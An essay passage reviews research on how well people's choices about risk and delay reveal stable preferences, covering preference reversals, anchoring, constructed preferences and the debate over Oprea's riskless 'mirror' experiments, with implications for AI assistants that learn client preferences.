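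Flexible models need a lot of data. Learned versions of expected utility and prospect theory could beat the classic formulas with a quarter and a fifth of the data respectively, or around 2,000 problems. When Peterson and colleagues used only as much data as earlier experiments had, theories written by people tended to do better. The best was BEAST, which *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes as the sum of an estimate of a gamble's average payoff, the average of a few imagined outcomes, and noise. Some of the imagined outcomes come from biased samples, such as one that treats all payoffs as equally likely. The unconstrained network did better than BEAST only as the amount of data grew.

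No client will answer thousands of questions about gambles, so a learner also has to use other people's choices. Peterson and colleagues trained the mixture model on all participants and then adjusted it to each one. Its mean squared error on participants' held-out choices was 0.058, 8% lower than prospect theory's 0.063.

There is little data on choices between gambles described in words, so *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tries training a model on BEAST's predictions for 20,000 numerical problems before training it on human choices. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) trains a network to learn a compact description of each person. Using these descriptions made predictions better than those of machine-learning models without them, and competitive with those of an established behavioural model.

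Context can improve predictions of people's choices even if it doesn't change what they want. Suppose a coin toss decides whether gamble A pays $11 or $12, gamble B pays $9 or $10, and gamble C pays nothing or $23. To someone with linear utility, A and C are both worth $2 more than B, so the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will choose A over B as often as C over B. But A is easy to compare with B because its lower payoff is more than B's higher one, while comparing C with B takes some arithmetic. This person will make more mistakes with C, and a network that takes both gambles as input will predict those mistakes, though the person's utility is the same throughout. Peterson and colleagues found that pairs in which every payoff of one gamble beats every payoff of the other were among the problems where the context-dependent network gained most. Some of the 2.5 points may therefore reflect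 how hard the gambles were to compare, which belongs in the behavioural model and not in u.

### When context can explain anything

The main objection to the context-dependent view is that if c can include anything, no pattern of choices could contradict it. The same objection applies to Stigler and Becker's account of tastes. No two choices happen in the same context, if only because the date differs, so a modeller can give each choice its own utility function. The resulting u(x, c) fits every possible history of choices, so it can't be used to predict the next one.

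The problem also arises with sensible contexts. Suppose an assistant scores its client's caution from 0 to 10, and the client's choices imply a score of 3 for car insurance and 6 for home insurance. A model with a separate score for each domain fits these choices perfectly. But if the client then asks about a pension, any score from 0 to 10 is compatible with the choices the assistant has seen.

Describing the context by a number instead of a label isn't enough to predict choices in a new context. A client might want a possible gain of $2 for every dollar at risk when the possible loss is $100, but only $1.50 when it is $1,000. The figure might fall by 50 cents each time the stakes grow tenfold, the part above $1 might halve each time, or the figure might return to $2 once a loss would really hurt. All three rules fit the observed choices exactly. To risk $10,000, though, the client would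 need a possible gain of $10,000 under the first rule, $12,500 under the second and $20,000 under the third.

What restores content is a restriction on how c can act, chosen before the new choices come in. A common one is that a context shifts everybody's preferences by the same amount:

caution of person n in context c = personal score of n + shift for c

Suppose the average customer scores 4 for car insurance, 7 for home insurance and 5 for pensions. The client with scores of 3 and 6 is one point below average in both insurance domains, so the model predicts a 4 for the pension. A client one point below average for cars and two points above for homes would contradict the model. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) describes a model with this structure. A neural network turns a description of the context into shifts in people's tastes, so the model can predict what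 someone will choose in a context where they haven't been observed.

Einav and colleagues tested a similar restriction at Alcoa. They allowed everyone's risk aversion to rise or fall together from one of the six domains to another. A single personal level of risk aversion could then explain the choices of about 30% of employees, and some of those must have matched by luck, given how many people chose the safest insurance. The restriction would let an assistant predict pension choices from insurance choices if it held, but it fails for most of the people in the best data on that question.

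A weaker restriction can still be useful. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) estimates the range of preferences that could explain each household's deductible choices on three lines of insurance, using a model that allows for more than expected utility. It then narrows the range by assuming that the household's preferences are the same across all three lines. For example, if a household's car policy implies a caution score between 2 and 6 and its home policy implies one between 5 and 9, its score must be between 5 and 6. If the ranges don't overlap, either the assumption or the model is wrong for that household.

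Economists have also begun to measure how much a model rules out. *Cumulative prospect theory*, the modern version of prospect theory, achieves 95% of the possible improvement over a naive baseline in predicting the average certainty equivalents of 25 lotteries. As *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out, this could mean that the theory is very good or that it can imitate almost any pattern. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, separate these possibilities by inventing many patterns of choice that real people need not show and fitting the model to those as well:

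restrictiveness = average error on invented patterns / average error of a simple baseline

A model that can fit anything scores 0, as u(x, c) does when c is unlimited. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 1. A good theory fits real choices well and invented ones badly. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a two-parameter version of prospect theory predicted people's certainty equivalents nearly as well as the full theory and several AI systems, while ruling out considerably more. A large language model was almost as accurate on the real data when asked for predictions directly as when allowed to write and run its own code. But the coding approach was much better at fitting invented patterns, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that it has found something specific about people.

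A model's ability to rule out patterns of choice matters most when the questions change. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, estimated models on some groups of participants and tested them on others. Flexible algorithms were slightly better at predicting new answers from the same group. In 95% of tests on a new group, prospect theory's error was at most 2.62 times the best achievable, compared with 6.42 times for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The methods did about equally well when both groups had faced the same lotteries. The flexible algorithms predicted poorly when the lotteries were different, because they had learned the answers to familiar questions without learning much about how people arrive at them.

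A developer who wants to claim that a client's preferences are stable in context should therefore hold back an entire context, such as every pension decision, when fitting the model. The system must be able to observe the features in c without looking at the choices it is meant to predict, and the developer must fix the features' effects in advance. The more usual test holds back a random tenth of the client's choices, but a model with a separate caution score for every domain would pass it easily and still be unable to predict pension decisions if it had been fitted without any.

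## Do people form their preferences only when asked?

On the constructed-preference view, people often have no answer until they are asked, whereas a context-dependent model assumes that the client already has one for every context, pensions included, and that the right question will reveal it. Slovic argues that when options are complex or unfamiliar, as gambles, careers and surgical treatments can be, people work out a preference on the spot rather than reading it off a "master list". For example, they may start from a prominent number and adjust it, or take whichever option is better on the most important feature. In a 2006 collection, Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein add that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Simon (2008) notes that people also change their preferences while they are deciding.

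### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets like this one:

- likely bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The bets are worth $3.95 and $3.94 on average. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it. They chose the likely bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

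These bets were imaginary, as were those in a second experiment, which asked for buying prices. In a third, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work in 1979 with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They addressed 13 possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists. The table gives the share of choices that contradicted the prices the same person gave.

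| Experiment | After choosing the likely bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, no money at stake | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, real money | 70% | 13% |

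The reversals in the last two rows made up about a quarter of all answers, whether or not money was at stake. People playing for money look less consistent in those rows because fewer of them chose the likely bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the likely bet put a higher price on the long shot.

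In an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the likely bet over the long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the likely bet and 550 for the long shot. If a price is the sum he values exactly as much as the bet, then he values 400 points as much as the likely bet, prefers the likely bet to the long shot, and values the long shot as much as 550 points. That would mean he prefers 400 points to 550, so no single ranking fits both his choices and his prices.

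An experimenter could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the likely bet, and then buying that bet from him for 400. He would again have no bet, but 150 fewer points. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about such a scheme. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

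Careless mistakes don't account for the pattern. Suppose a share p of students truly prefer the likely bet in both tasks, and everyone sometimes reports the wrong preference. We can then calculate p × (1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25, from how often each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs. In all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the calculated value was about 0.27 or more. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers, but Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for much more general kinds of randomness and reached a similar conclusion. They found that people were quite regular within choices and within valuations, but the two tasks seemed to involve very different mental processes. Collins and James (2015) likewise attribute reversals to both random choice and a difference between the tasks.

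### How the question affects the answer

A reversal could occur because people's choices run in a circle or because their prices don't match their choices. Slovic, Tversky and Kahneman separated these causes in 1990 by also offering people a sure amount between their two prices. For example, the student above priced the long shot at 550 points, so he should keep it if offered a sure 475. Slovic reports that only 10% of reversals involved circular choices. Nearly two-thirds of reversals occurred mainly because people had priced the long shot above sums they would choose over it. He adds that the experiment shows only that choices and prices disagree, not that choices reveal the true preference and prices are mistaken.

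Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In their first experiment, students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for likely bets. A learner that inferred risk attitudes from the long-shot prices would classify the students as risk-seeking. Yet in about half of their choices, they took the likely bet, which offered almost the same average payout with much less risk.

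The unit of the answer also matters. Pricing a bet in dollars may draw attention to its dollar amounts. When experimenters replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. When choosing, people seem to favour whichever feature gives them the best reason. In a road safety problem, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

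Slovic describes the same effect with delayed payments. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% named a higher sum for the later one. Assuming linear utility and exponential discounting, a learner trained only on the choices would infer that most participants discount at more than 13.6% a year, while one trained only on the prices would infer that most discount at less.

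### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

A learner may not avoid the problem by asking every question in one format and checking that the answers fit together, because answers can be consistent with each other and still depend on an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The students had a chance of having to buy a product based on their answers. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the correlation between the number and the price offered was between 0.32 and 0.52. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

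People might find the price of a keyboard hard to judge, so Ariely and colleagues also used an experience that people could sample first. They played 132 people an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The first group asked for 40 cents on average, and the second asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in about the same proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

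The team calls this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices and that the first decision fixes a point in that range, which guides later decisions. Someone who remembers paying $25 for an ordinary wine will offer more than $25 for a rare one. Their prices will pass every test of consistency, even if the original $25 came from an irrelevant number.

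The starting point can also be the first item in a series. In another experiment, 90 students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who began with the shortest asked for $3.78, then $5.56, then $7.15, while those who began with the longest asked for $5.16, then $3.65, then $2.01. Both groups sensibly asked for more for longer noises, but the first group wanted about 50% more than the second for the 300-second noise.

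These students also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The irrelevant numbers had no detectable effect on those rankings, so people may have known how unpleasant the noise was without knowing what that was worth in money. But the effect also appeared without money. When people in a further experiment traded noise against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, those first asked about three minutes of noise tolerated 162 seconds of it, compared with 82 seconds for those first asked about one minute.

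### How well the anchoring results hold up

Psychologists call the influence of such a starting number anchoring, and it is well established as a general effect on judgement. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that answers given after high and low numbers differed by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. The difference remained large after a correction for publication bias. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who sees the high number gives a higher answer than one who sees the low number about 72% of the time. But the effect was smaller, or absent, when the number was random or when participants had an incentive to answer carefully, and both were true of the experiment with social security numbers.

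Anchors have shifted prices less than estimates of facts. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary products and found very weak effects (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Yoon, Fong and Dimoka combined earlier data with new replications and also found weaker effects than the original (*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, 2019). In a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found that the typical correlation between the anchor and the price was moderate, and lower than in the early experiments (*Anchoring in Economics*, 2020).

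Researchers disagree about what one of the replications shows. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with unpleasant noises and took their results as a reason to doubt the original. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) reply that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A replication that fails to detect an effect may be too imprecise to rule it out.

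Maniadis and colleagues also make a general argument for caution that holds whoever is right about the noises. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real, and that their experiments detect 80% of the real effects but also report 5% of those that aren't real. Out of 1,000 effects, they will report 80 real ones and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the reported effects will be false. A few independent replications would remove most of the false ones.

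The most relevant result for risk preferences comes from Fudenberg and colleagues, who found no anchoring in the prices of simple lotteries. Ariely and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Johnson and Schkade that did find anchoring, using certainty equivalents. On this evidence, an arbitrary number affects how people value gambles much less reliably than asking them to price gambles instead of choosing between them, which has changed people's answers in laboratories and a casino for decades.

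### Judging amounts by their rank

In 2006, the psychologist Neil Stewart and colleagues proposed decision by sampling, a theory of where a utility curve might come from if people don't already have one in mind. It assumes that people can't judge an amount in isolation, so they compare it with other amounts they remember or have just seen. The value they give it is the share of those amounts it exceeds.

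Suppose a client values each amount of money by the share of the other amounts on display that it exceeds. An assistant shows the client $10, $20, $50, $100 and $500. The $100 exceeds three of the other four, so its value is 0.75, while the $500 has a value of 1 and the $10 a value of 0. If the client weights these values by the stated probabilities, a coin toss for $500 or $10 is worth 0.5, and the client prefers a sure $100. If the assistant instead shows $10, $100, $400, $450 and $500, the $100 exceeds only one of the others and its value falls to 0.25. The client now prefers the coin toss, although neither option has changed. An observer who fitted a utility curve would conclude that the client was risk-averse in the first case and risk-seeking in the second.

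Stewart, Reimers and Harris tested this in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions* (2015). They varied the amounts, probabilities and delays in the choices they gave people, and the fitted curves changed shape as the theory predicts. They concluded that there is no stable link between an amount of money and its subjective value. If so, an algorithm that estimates ρ is partly measuring the effect of the questions it selects.

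Alempaki and colleagues, including Stewart, re-examined the result in 2019. They reproduced the change in the fitted curves many times, but they also found it in experiments where decision by sampling predicts no change. The effect was missing when they compared people's choices directly, without fitting a model. Their simulations showed that the change in the curves could come from fitting a slightly wrong model.

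Such an error can arise even if the client's preferences never change, for example when a learner fits one utility curve to both small and large bets. The experiments therefore provide little support for decision by sampling as an account of how people choose. They do show that a fitted utility curve can depend heavily on the amounts in the questions, so a developer should check that the estimate holds for different amounts before treating it as a fact about the client.

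### Does practice uncover a preference that was there?

Plott, who had failed to discredit the psychologists in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this account, people's first answers are impulsive and their later ones come closer to what they want. Most laboratory experiments would then stop too early, and a learner should give more weight to a client's later answers.

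The best evidence that people have preferences before they are asked comes from market experiments. *The preference reversal phenomenon*, by Cox and Grether, found reversals in the first round of an auction, but the usual pattern disappeared as participants repeated the auction and saw the results. Slovic accepts that this experiment and one by Chu and Chu eliminated reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Incentives alone did much less in Grether and Plott's experiment, and most of the 14 roulette players still reversed after three rounds of careful questioning.

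However, people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. The student who priced the long shot at 550 points could stop losing money by lowering that price or by choosing the long shot in future. Either change would make his answers consistent, but the two imply opposite preferences. To show that practice uncovers an existing preference, an experimenter would have to give similar people different starting points and find that their answers converge.

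Ariely and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 53 students, who bid in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening to noises. The researchers first asked some groups about a payment of 10 cents and others about a payment of $1. Over nine auctions, bids within each group generally moved closer together, but the price each group settled on depended on the amount it had first been asked about. Students in the 10-cent groups earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and those in the $1 groups earned 59 cents.

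Ariely and colleagues also point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids towards the market price. The bidders may have been learning what they wanted or just following other people. Later replications found only weak anchoring, so the noise auctions are not decisive, but there is still much better evidence that practice makes people consistent than that it reveals what they wanted all along. Savers rarely get this kind of practice with pensions, because they choose one only a few times in their lives and wait decades for the feedback.

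### Strong and weak construction

The claim that people construct their preferences can mean two things. Under strong construction, nothing that exists before the question is asked could make one answer truer than another. Under weak construction, people already have values, but several answers are consistent with them, and the question determines which one people give.

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* offers some of the most striking evidence for the strong version. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends to pay to whitewash a fence. The researchers first asked some students whether they would pay to attend a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if paid. The first group was later willing to pay, while the second wanted to be paid, and both named larger amounts for a longer reading. So the opening question affected even whether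 students saw the reading as desirable or undesirable.

Most of the other evidence fits the weak version better. Nearly everyone preferred the keyboard to the trackball, and how annoying people found a noise compared with missing a bus didn't depend on their social security number. People who reverse their preferences between bets seem to care about both the chance of winning and the size of the prize. The task changes how much weight they give each concern but doesn't create either one.

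Both versions can look like context dependence, because a function u(x, c) can include the wording of the question in c. To distinguish them, researchers can ask two similar groups different questions, then ask both the same question in the same circumstances. If the present context determines the preference, the two groups should give the same answers. If the earlier question created the preference, their answers should still differ.

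In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 44 students priced three noises. Before each price, one group answered a question about 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the other answered the same questions in reverse order. Both groups had just considered 50 cents when they priced the second noise, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for an average of 44 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. At the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents had just considered 90, yet it still asked for less than the other group (45 cents versus 63). The first question still affected prices more than the latest one did, as we would expect if people form their preferences when asked.

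A modeller could add the first question to c but, as with the earthquake, would have to specify in advance how it matters. If people construct their preferences when asked, the same cue should have less effect on someone who has already settled on a price than on someone who hasn't, and this can be tested. The experiment had only 44 students and has a mixed record of replication, so it is more useful as a model for future tests than as proof, and its result may not carry over to gambles or pensions.

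If weak construction is right, a learner can recover the answers that hold across different ways of asking, but not a single number for the strength of a preference. Suppose a client's choices imply a discount rate of 18% a year, while the prices the client puts on delayed payments imply 9%. Under both rates, the client would turn down a safe investment that returns 5% and accept one that returns 25%. At 12%, the two rates give different answers, so the assistant has no settled preference to act on. Averaging the rates to get 13.5% would imply that the client rejects the 12% investment, when the client has given no consistent answer about it.

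If people form their preferences only when asked, the learner picks up how questions produce answers. That helps predict what the client will say but doesn't identify anything the client wanted beforehand. An assistant that asks the first question about retirement may then help create the preference it later serves. Developers can test for this by randomly giving similar clients different opening questions, then asking them all the same later questions and comparing their answers. If the opening question has a lasting effect, consistent later answers don't show that the preference existed before the first question. Slovic quotes advice to survey designers that would apply here, which is to work as architects who help people build a defensible view rather than as archaeologists who uncover one.

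## Do odd choices about risk and delay reflect preferences or mistakes?

A client who pays $4.50 for a 10% chance of $25 loses $2 on average. An assistant acting for the client should keep buying tickets at that price if the client enjoys long shots, but stop if the client has misjudged what the ticket is worth. Even perfectly consistent answers would fit either explanation, because people can make the same mistake every time. Economists have therefore tried removing the risk from the ticket to see whether people still overpay.

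### Lotteries without risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports experiments in which participants priced sets of 100 boxes, some containing money. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 each and 90 held nothing. In the lottery version, a participant who acquired the set received the contents of one randomly chosen box, which gave a 10% chance of $25. In the "deterministic mirror" version, the participant received the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. The two versions looked almost identical on screen. Someone who likes or dislikes risk can reasonably price the lottery above or below $2.50, but pricing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake that loses money.

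When people price lotteries, they usually show what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. They overpay for unlikely gains and underpay for likely ones. They also overpay to avoid unlikely losses, but would rather gamble on a likely loss than pay its average cost to avoid it. Prospect theory attributes this pattern to probability weighting, which inflates small chances and shrinks large ones.

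The 184 people in Oprea's main experiment priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. Errors in the direction of the fourfold pattern were 97% as large for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. In one loss-aversion task, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and half a gain. The mirror of this set pays more than zero whenever the gain is above $10, but participants demanded a considerably larger gain.

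People who showed the pattern more strongly in lotteries also tended to show it more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, people would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are laborious to value properly. Oprea thinks people take shortcuts to avoid the effort of setting up the problem at all. Difficult sums don't seem to be the cause, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference.

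Replacing the price list with another way of eliciting prices changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it changed them in the same way for mirrors and lotteries. Some of the disagreement between elicitation methods described earlier may therefore have little to do with risk. Mirrors and lotteries also differed more when Oprea tested university students with more training and five times the stakes. The fourfold pattern was then 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. More careful participants distinguished more clearly between mirrors and lotteries.

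### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in early 2025 and blamed the result on a confusing experiment. Before setting prices, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a sample lottery and four about its mirror, trying again until they were right. According to Simonsohn's post on the blog Data Colada, 75% of participants made at least one error on these questions. In addition, 21% violated dominance, meaning they priced an option above one that was better in every respect, such as valuing 10 boxes of $25 more highly than 90. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%. Among the 25% who made no errors on the questions, the median price of a mirror was its exact value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory.

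*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) puts the share of people who valued 90 boxes below 10 at 55%, so the exact rate of incoherence is uncertain. But it too attributes the mirror results mainly to random choices by people who fail this kind of test.

Random answers can imitate the fourfold pattern because the correct prices lie near the ends of the scale. Suppose four people in five price every set of boxes at exactly its average, and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average prices are

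10% chance of $25: 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

90% chance of $25: 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50

A researcher who assumed linear utility would conclude that people treat a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%. The same calculation with losses produces the other half of the pattern. Yet nobody in the group likes or dislikes risk. The median prices are exactly right because there are too few random answers to shift them.

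Careless participants also create a correlation between mirrors and lotteries. If the same fifth of the group answers at random in both, they will make large errors in both while everyone else makes none. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) posted a revised version of the critique that adds this explanation.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) mainly responds that the critics' result depends on using medians. The error-free participants' average mirror prices still deviate from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory in every task that measures the pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. Oprea also says that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that they did, since the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last.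 Only 10% of participants consistently gave answers suggesting they had mistaken the mirror for a lottery.

Oprea adds that about 75% of the deviations, in both mirrors and lotteries, go in the direction that prospect theory predicts, which suggests a systematic shortcut. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because purely random answers to the fourfold tasks would go in that direction about 82% of the time. The correct price of a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, and nine-tenths of the numbers between $0 and $25 are higher than that. For a 25% chance, the correct price is $6.25, and three-quarters of the numbers are higher.

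A better argument is that participants who made more errors on the questions showed the pattern more strongly in both lotteries and mirrors. If they had merely confused mirrors with lotteries, the confusion should have affected only their mirror prices. Oprea takes this as a sign of low effort, and his account predicts noisy, inattentive answers as one response to complexity. Both sides therefore agree that many participants did not work out what the boxes were worth, but they disagree about whether people in ordinary lottery experiments are equally careless. The much lower rate of incoherent answers in earlier studies suggests they are not.

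Experimenters can avoid the problem by offering a simple choice, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. Random answers then pull the results towards an even split, which can't be mistaken for a preference. When Wu ran such an experiment, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but they showed no such difference with mirrors. The lottery results only partly fit prospect theory, since just half the participants chose the 10% lottery. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which people given simple choices chose between mirrors in nearly the same way as between lotteries.

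### Would a shared mistake refute prospect theory?

Prospect theory could be right even if people misprice mirrors. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as that people notice changes in brightness more readily than its absolute level. They expected similar patterns where there is no risk, and wrote that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this reading, finding the pattern in mirrors supports the theory.

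Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what would be good for the person, whereas economists more often use it for whatever the person chooses. Prospect theory can accurately predict what a client will do without describing what an assistant should try to achieve for the client. Wakker mentions earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto that used the theory this way, estimating people's biases in order to remove them and recover the tastes underneath.

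Correcting for loss aversion can reverse a decision. A client who counts losses double but otherwise has linear utility values a coin toss to win $15,000 or lose $10,000 at −$2,500, and refuses it. If the double weight is a mistake, the assistant should remove it and accept the toss on the client's behalf, since the toss is then worth $2,500.

### Three tests for mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of deciding which choices to correct, using data from more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice improvable if someone who had the same information as the chooser, knew exactly what the chooser wanted and made no mistakes in pursuing it would choose differently. That hypothetical person is close to an ideal assistant. The paper, released in March 2026, still cites both the critique of Oprea and his reply as working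 papers.

In the basic task, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time. Participants took it about three-quarters of the time.

The team also studied the common ratio effect, a violation of expected utility theory. Someone who prefers a sure $23 to an 80% chance of $30 should also prefer a 20% chance of $23 to a 16% chance of $30, because both probabilities are a fifth as large. But participants chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often when the probabilities were lower.

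The table shows how three tests classify people's preference for the sure amount. The riskless tasks replaced the gamble with a formula for a fixed payment, such as 0.8 × $30.

| Test | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Did people correctly fill in a table of the odds and prizes? | 75% chose the sure amount if they did, 67% if they didn't | Caution is not a mistake |
| Did they rate their confidence at 50 or more out of 100? | 78% chose the safer option if they did, 43% if they didn't | Gambling is the mistake |
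| Did they make the same choices in riskless tasks? | 76% chose the sure amount over a gamble, and 64% chose it over a formula | Caution is a mistake |

A learner that relied on one of these tests could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a learner that relied on another.

The comprehension test misses too many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where the larger payment is objectively the right choice, it failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices because the people who made them had filled in the table correctly.

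Confidence ratings are ambiguous. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in a risky choice, the main reason in half of the cases was that they couldn't know what they would get. They took this to mean that people were rating the gamble rather than the quality of their decision. *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) reports a follow-up question from the same survey. In 74% of the cases where people had given this main reason, they said that not knowing the payout made it hard to tell which option they preferred. Low confidence may therefore reflect real indecision, though Enke and Graeber agree that it doesn't reliably identify mistakes.

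The third test uses Oprea's strategy. Bernheim and colleagues attribute most of the matching pattern to people who thought the riskless tasks were risky. When participants described the options before choosing, their descriptions showed this misunderstanding in 12% of riskless tasks. They chose the sure amount over the formula in 71% of those tasks and 53% of the rest. Correct answers would give 50%.

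The team also ran a version much closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 people. Payments depended on one ticket from a bag in the risky tasks and on all the tickets in the riskless tasks. With a prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk, people chose the sure amount in 53% of them, compared with 76% of the risky tasks. Among participants who made no errors in the comprehension quiz, the figures were 49% and 81%. So the people who best understood the tasks were more cautious about gambles than participants overall, and showed no caution in the riskless tasks.

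This also counts against the idea that low effort causes caution. Oprea did find that careless participants showed the lottery pattern more strongly, but the format may explain the difference, because random answers exaggerate the fourfold pattern in a price list and weaken caution in a choice between two options.

These experiments remove much of the evidence that caution is a mistake, but they don't prove it is a preference. In one of them, 82% of participants said they had done calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the risky ones. If people use a shortcut only when they gamble, riskless tasks can't reveal it. The experiments also didn't test loss aversion or gambles with losses, so the case for treating those patterns as mistakes still depends largely on the disputed mirror data.

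### Delay without waiting

Enke, Graeber and Oprea applied the same strategy to time in *Complexity and Time* (2025). In their "atemporal mirrors", participants face the arithmetic of discounting but don't have to wait for the money. Suppose a payment starts at $100 and shrinks by 4% at each step, and the participant receives today whatever remains. The payment is worth $96 after one step and $100 × 0.96²⁴ = $37.54 after 24.

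Someone who estimates these amounts roughly might say $87 and $40. Those answers imply that the payment shrinks by 13% in a single step but by only 3.7% per step over 24 steps. The difference comes entirely from not adjusting enough for the number of steps, but it would look like hyperbolic discounting if the steps were months of delay.

Enke and Graeber give four findings as evidence that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake. People whose discounting was more hyperbolic were less certain of their answers, answered less consistently when they saw the same list of choices again, and showed a similar pattern in the problems without delay. Making the choices more complex also made discounting more hyperbolic.

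Participants may have confused the problems without delay with real waiting, just as some people confused mirrors with lotteries. The evidence from repeated and more complex choices doesn't depend on those problems, so the conclusion about time is better supported than the one about risk. But random answers could be a cause here too. If four people in five gave the exact values in the example and the fifth answered at random between $0 and $100, the averages would again be about $87 and $40.

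If either explanation is right, a client whose choices look hyperbolic may not be torn between present and future, in which case locking up their savings wouldn't help. An assistant would do better to show them what each option pays after the same number of years. This applies only to choices about money. The earlier meta-analysis found that present bias is stronger for effort and other rewards, and a person who puts off tedious work does not necessarily misunderstand compound interest.

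### Blurred amounts

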